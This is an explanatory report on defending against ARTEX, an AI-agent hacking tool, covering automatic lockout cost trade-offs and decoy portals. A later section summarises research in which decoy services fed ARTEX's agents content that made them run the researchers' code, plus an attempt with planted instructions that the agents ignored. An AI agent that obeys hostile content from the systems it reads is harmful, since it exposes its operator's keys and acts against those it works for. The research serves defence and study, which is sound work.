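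The Amazon executives in DiMolfetta's 1 December article were more cautious, because attackers can blend in even though their tools leave traces. That fits what the FBI observed in November. An agent that logs in with a real employee's password looks like that employee until it does something unusual.

A rule that detects ARTEX in ten seconds provides little protection if it only sends an email that an administrator reads hours later. The security training organisation SANS has published a similar criticism of information sharing, arguing that it helps people coordinate with each other but is too slow for attacks that run at machine speed. This slightly undervalues alerts, since administrators can act on them weeks before an attack, but it is right once an intruder is inside.

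### Letting machines cut off access

The FBI's December notice recommended automatic containment because AI-driven attacks are so fast. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often hand their access to another group, and Mandiant found that the median time before they do so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If an organisation leaves a minor alarm until the morning, a more dangerous group may have had access to its systems all night.

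The main objection to automatic lockouts is that alarms are often wrong. A mistaken lockout may waste only a few minutes of someone's time, or stop a factory. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the extra loss if the system waits for a person, and C the loss from a mistaken lockout. Acting automatically is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C.

Suppose waiting would cost Penhallow $500,000 in a real attack, and wrongly disabling one account costs $500. Disabling accounts automatically then saves money on average if more than about one alarm in a thousand is real. Real intrusions are rare, so frequent false alarms can push the share below that threshold. If Penhallow suffers one intrusion a year and its detector raises ten false alarms a day, only one alarm in 3,651 is real, and the company would be better off leaving the decision to a person. With a better detector that raises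 one false alarm a week, one alarm in 53 would be real, and disabling the account automatically would be well worth it.

Even the better detector shouldn't take every action automatically. If shutting down the whole ordering portal by mistake would cost $50,000, doing so automatically is worthwhile only if at least about one alarm in eleven is real. (The amounts and alarm rates are invented.) Penhallow might therefore let the system automatically disable a single account or disconnect a laptop, but require a person to approve anything that stops the business. Every automatic action should also be easy to undo.

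The FBI's December notice contains a version of this problem, because it recommends both automatic containment and checking the listed network addresses before blocking them. The two recommendations are compatible if the automatic system responds to what an account is doing inside the network and people check the addresses. An organisation that fed the FBI's list straight into an automatic blocker would skip the recommended check and could cut off its own customers.

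Intruders can also exploit automatic defences. If an account locks after several failed logins, an attacker can lock out the security team by entering wrong passwords on purpose. Organisations need a protected way for administrators to get back in, and they need to test it before an emergency.

Automated defences seem fairly well justified for an unclassified system full of public and purchased material. A mistaken lockout might stop an analyst from reading for a morning, while an intruder left alone over a weekend could learn what several agencies are interested in. The operators may already have had such defences, and nobody has said publicly how they removed the intruders.

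### Flaws in ARTEX itself

ARTEX's users are also vulnerable to attack. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes research that three teams published in late November on how a target could attack the program being used against it.

NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, ran unmodified copies of ARTEX against decoy services. On the first six decoys, ARTEX's agents ran the researchers' code in 33 of 36 attempts, once after only 27 seconds. The code ran in the same part of the system that holds the operator's passwords and keys. The Danish consultancy Baldur Security achieved a similar result by a different method, and Café Security Research found related weaknesses by reading ARTEX's source code. Kevin Joensen of Baldur Security wrote that "ARTEX offers no sandboxing and everything is mashed together", meaning that the program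 doesn't isolate risky work from the passwords and keys.

The 92% success rate calls for some caution because NebuSec chose the scenarios and used only two AI models, and Baldur Security documented a single run. Neither team broke out of ARTEX's own compartment into the computer it runs on. NebuSec also tried a cruder trick, planting eight sets of plain instructions for the agents to follow, but they carried out none of them.

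Most organisations would be unwise to strike back this way. The attacker may be running ARTEX on a computer hijacked from another victim, and breaking into it could be a crime. The flaws may not last either, because ARTEX is open-source and a competent user can fix them in their own copy. Police and intelligence agencies, which can get legal authority for such operations, may find the research more useful.

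A decoy can help an ordinary company defend itself without attacking anyone. Penhallow could set up a fake supplier portal that only records visitors, and tell no supplier about it. Harmless internet scanners would still find it, so a visit alone would mean little. But if Penhallow left a false password there and someone then tried it on the real portal, there would be hardly any innocent explanation, and the company could safely block that login automatically, even at night.
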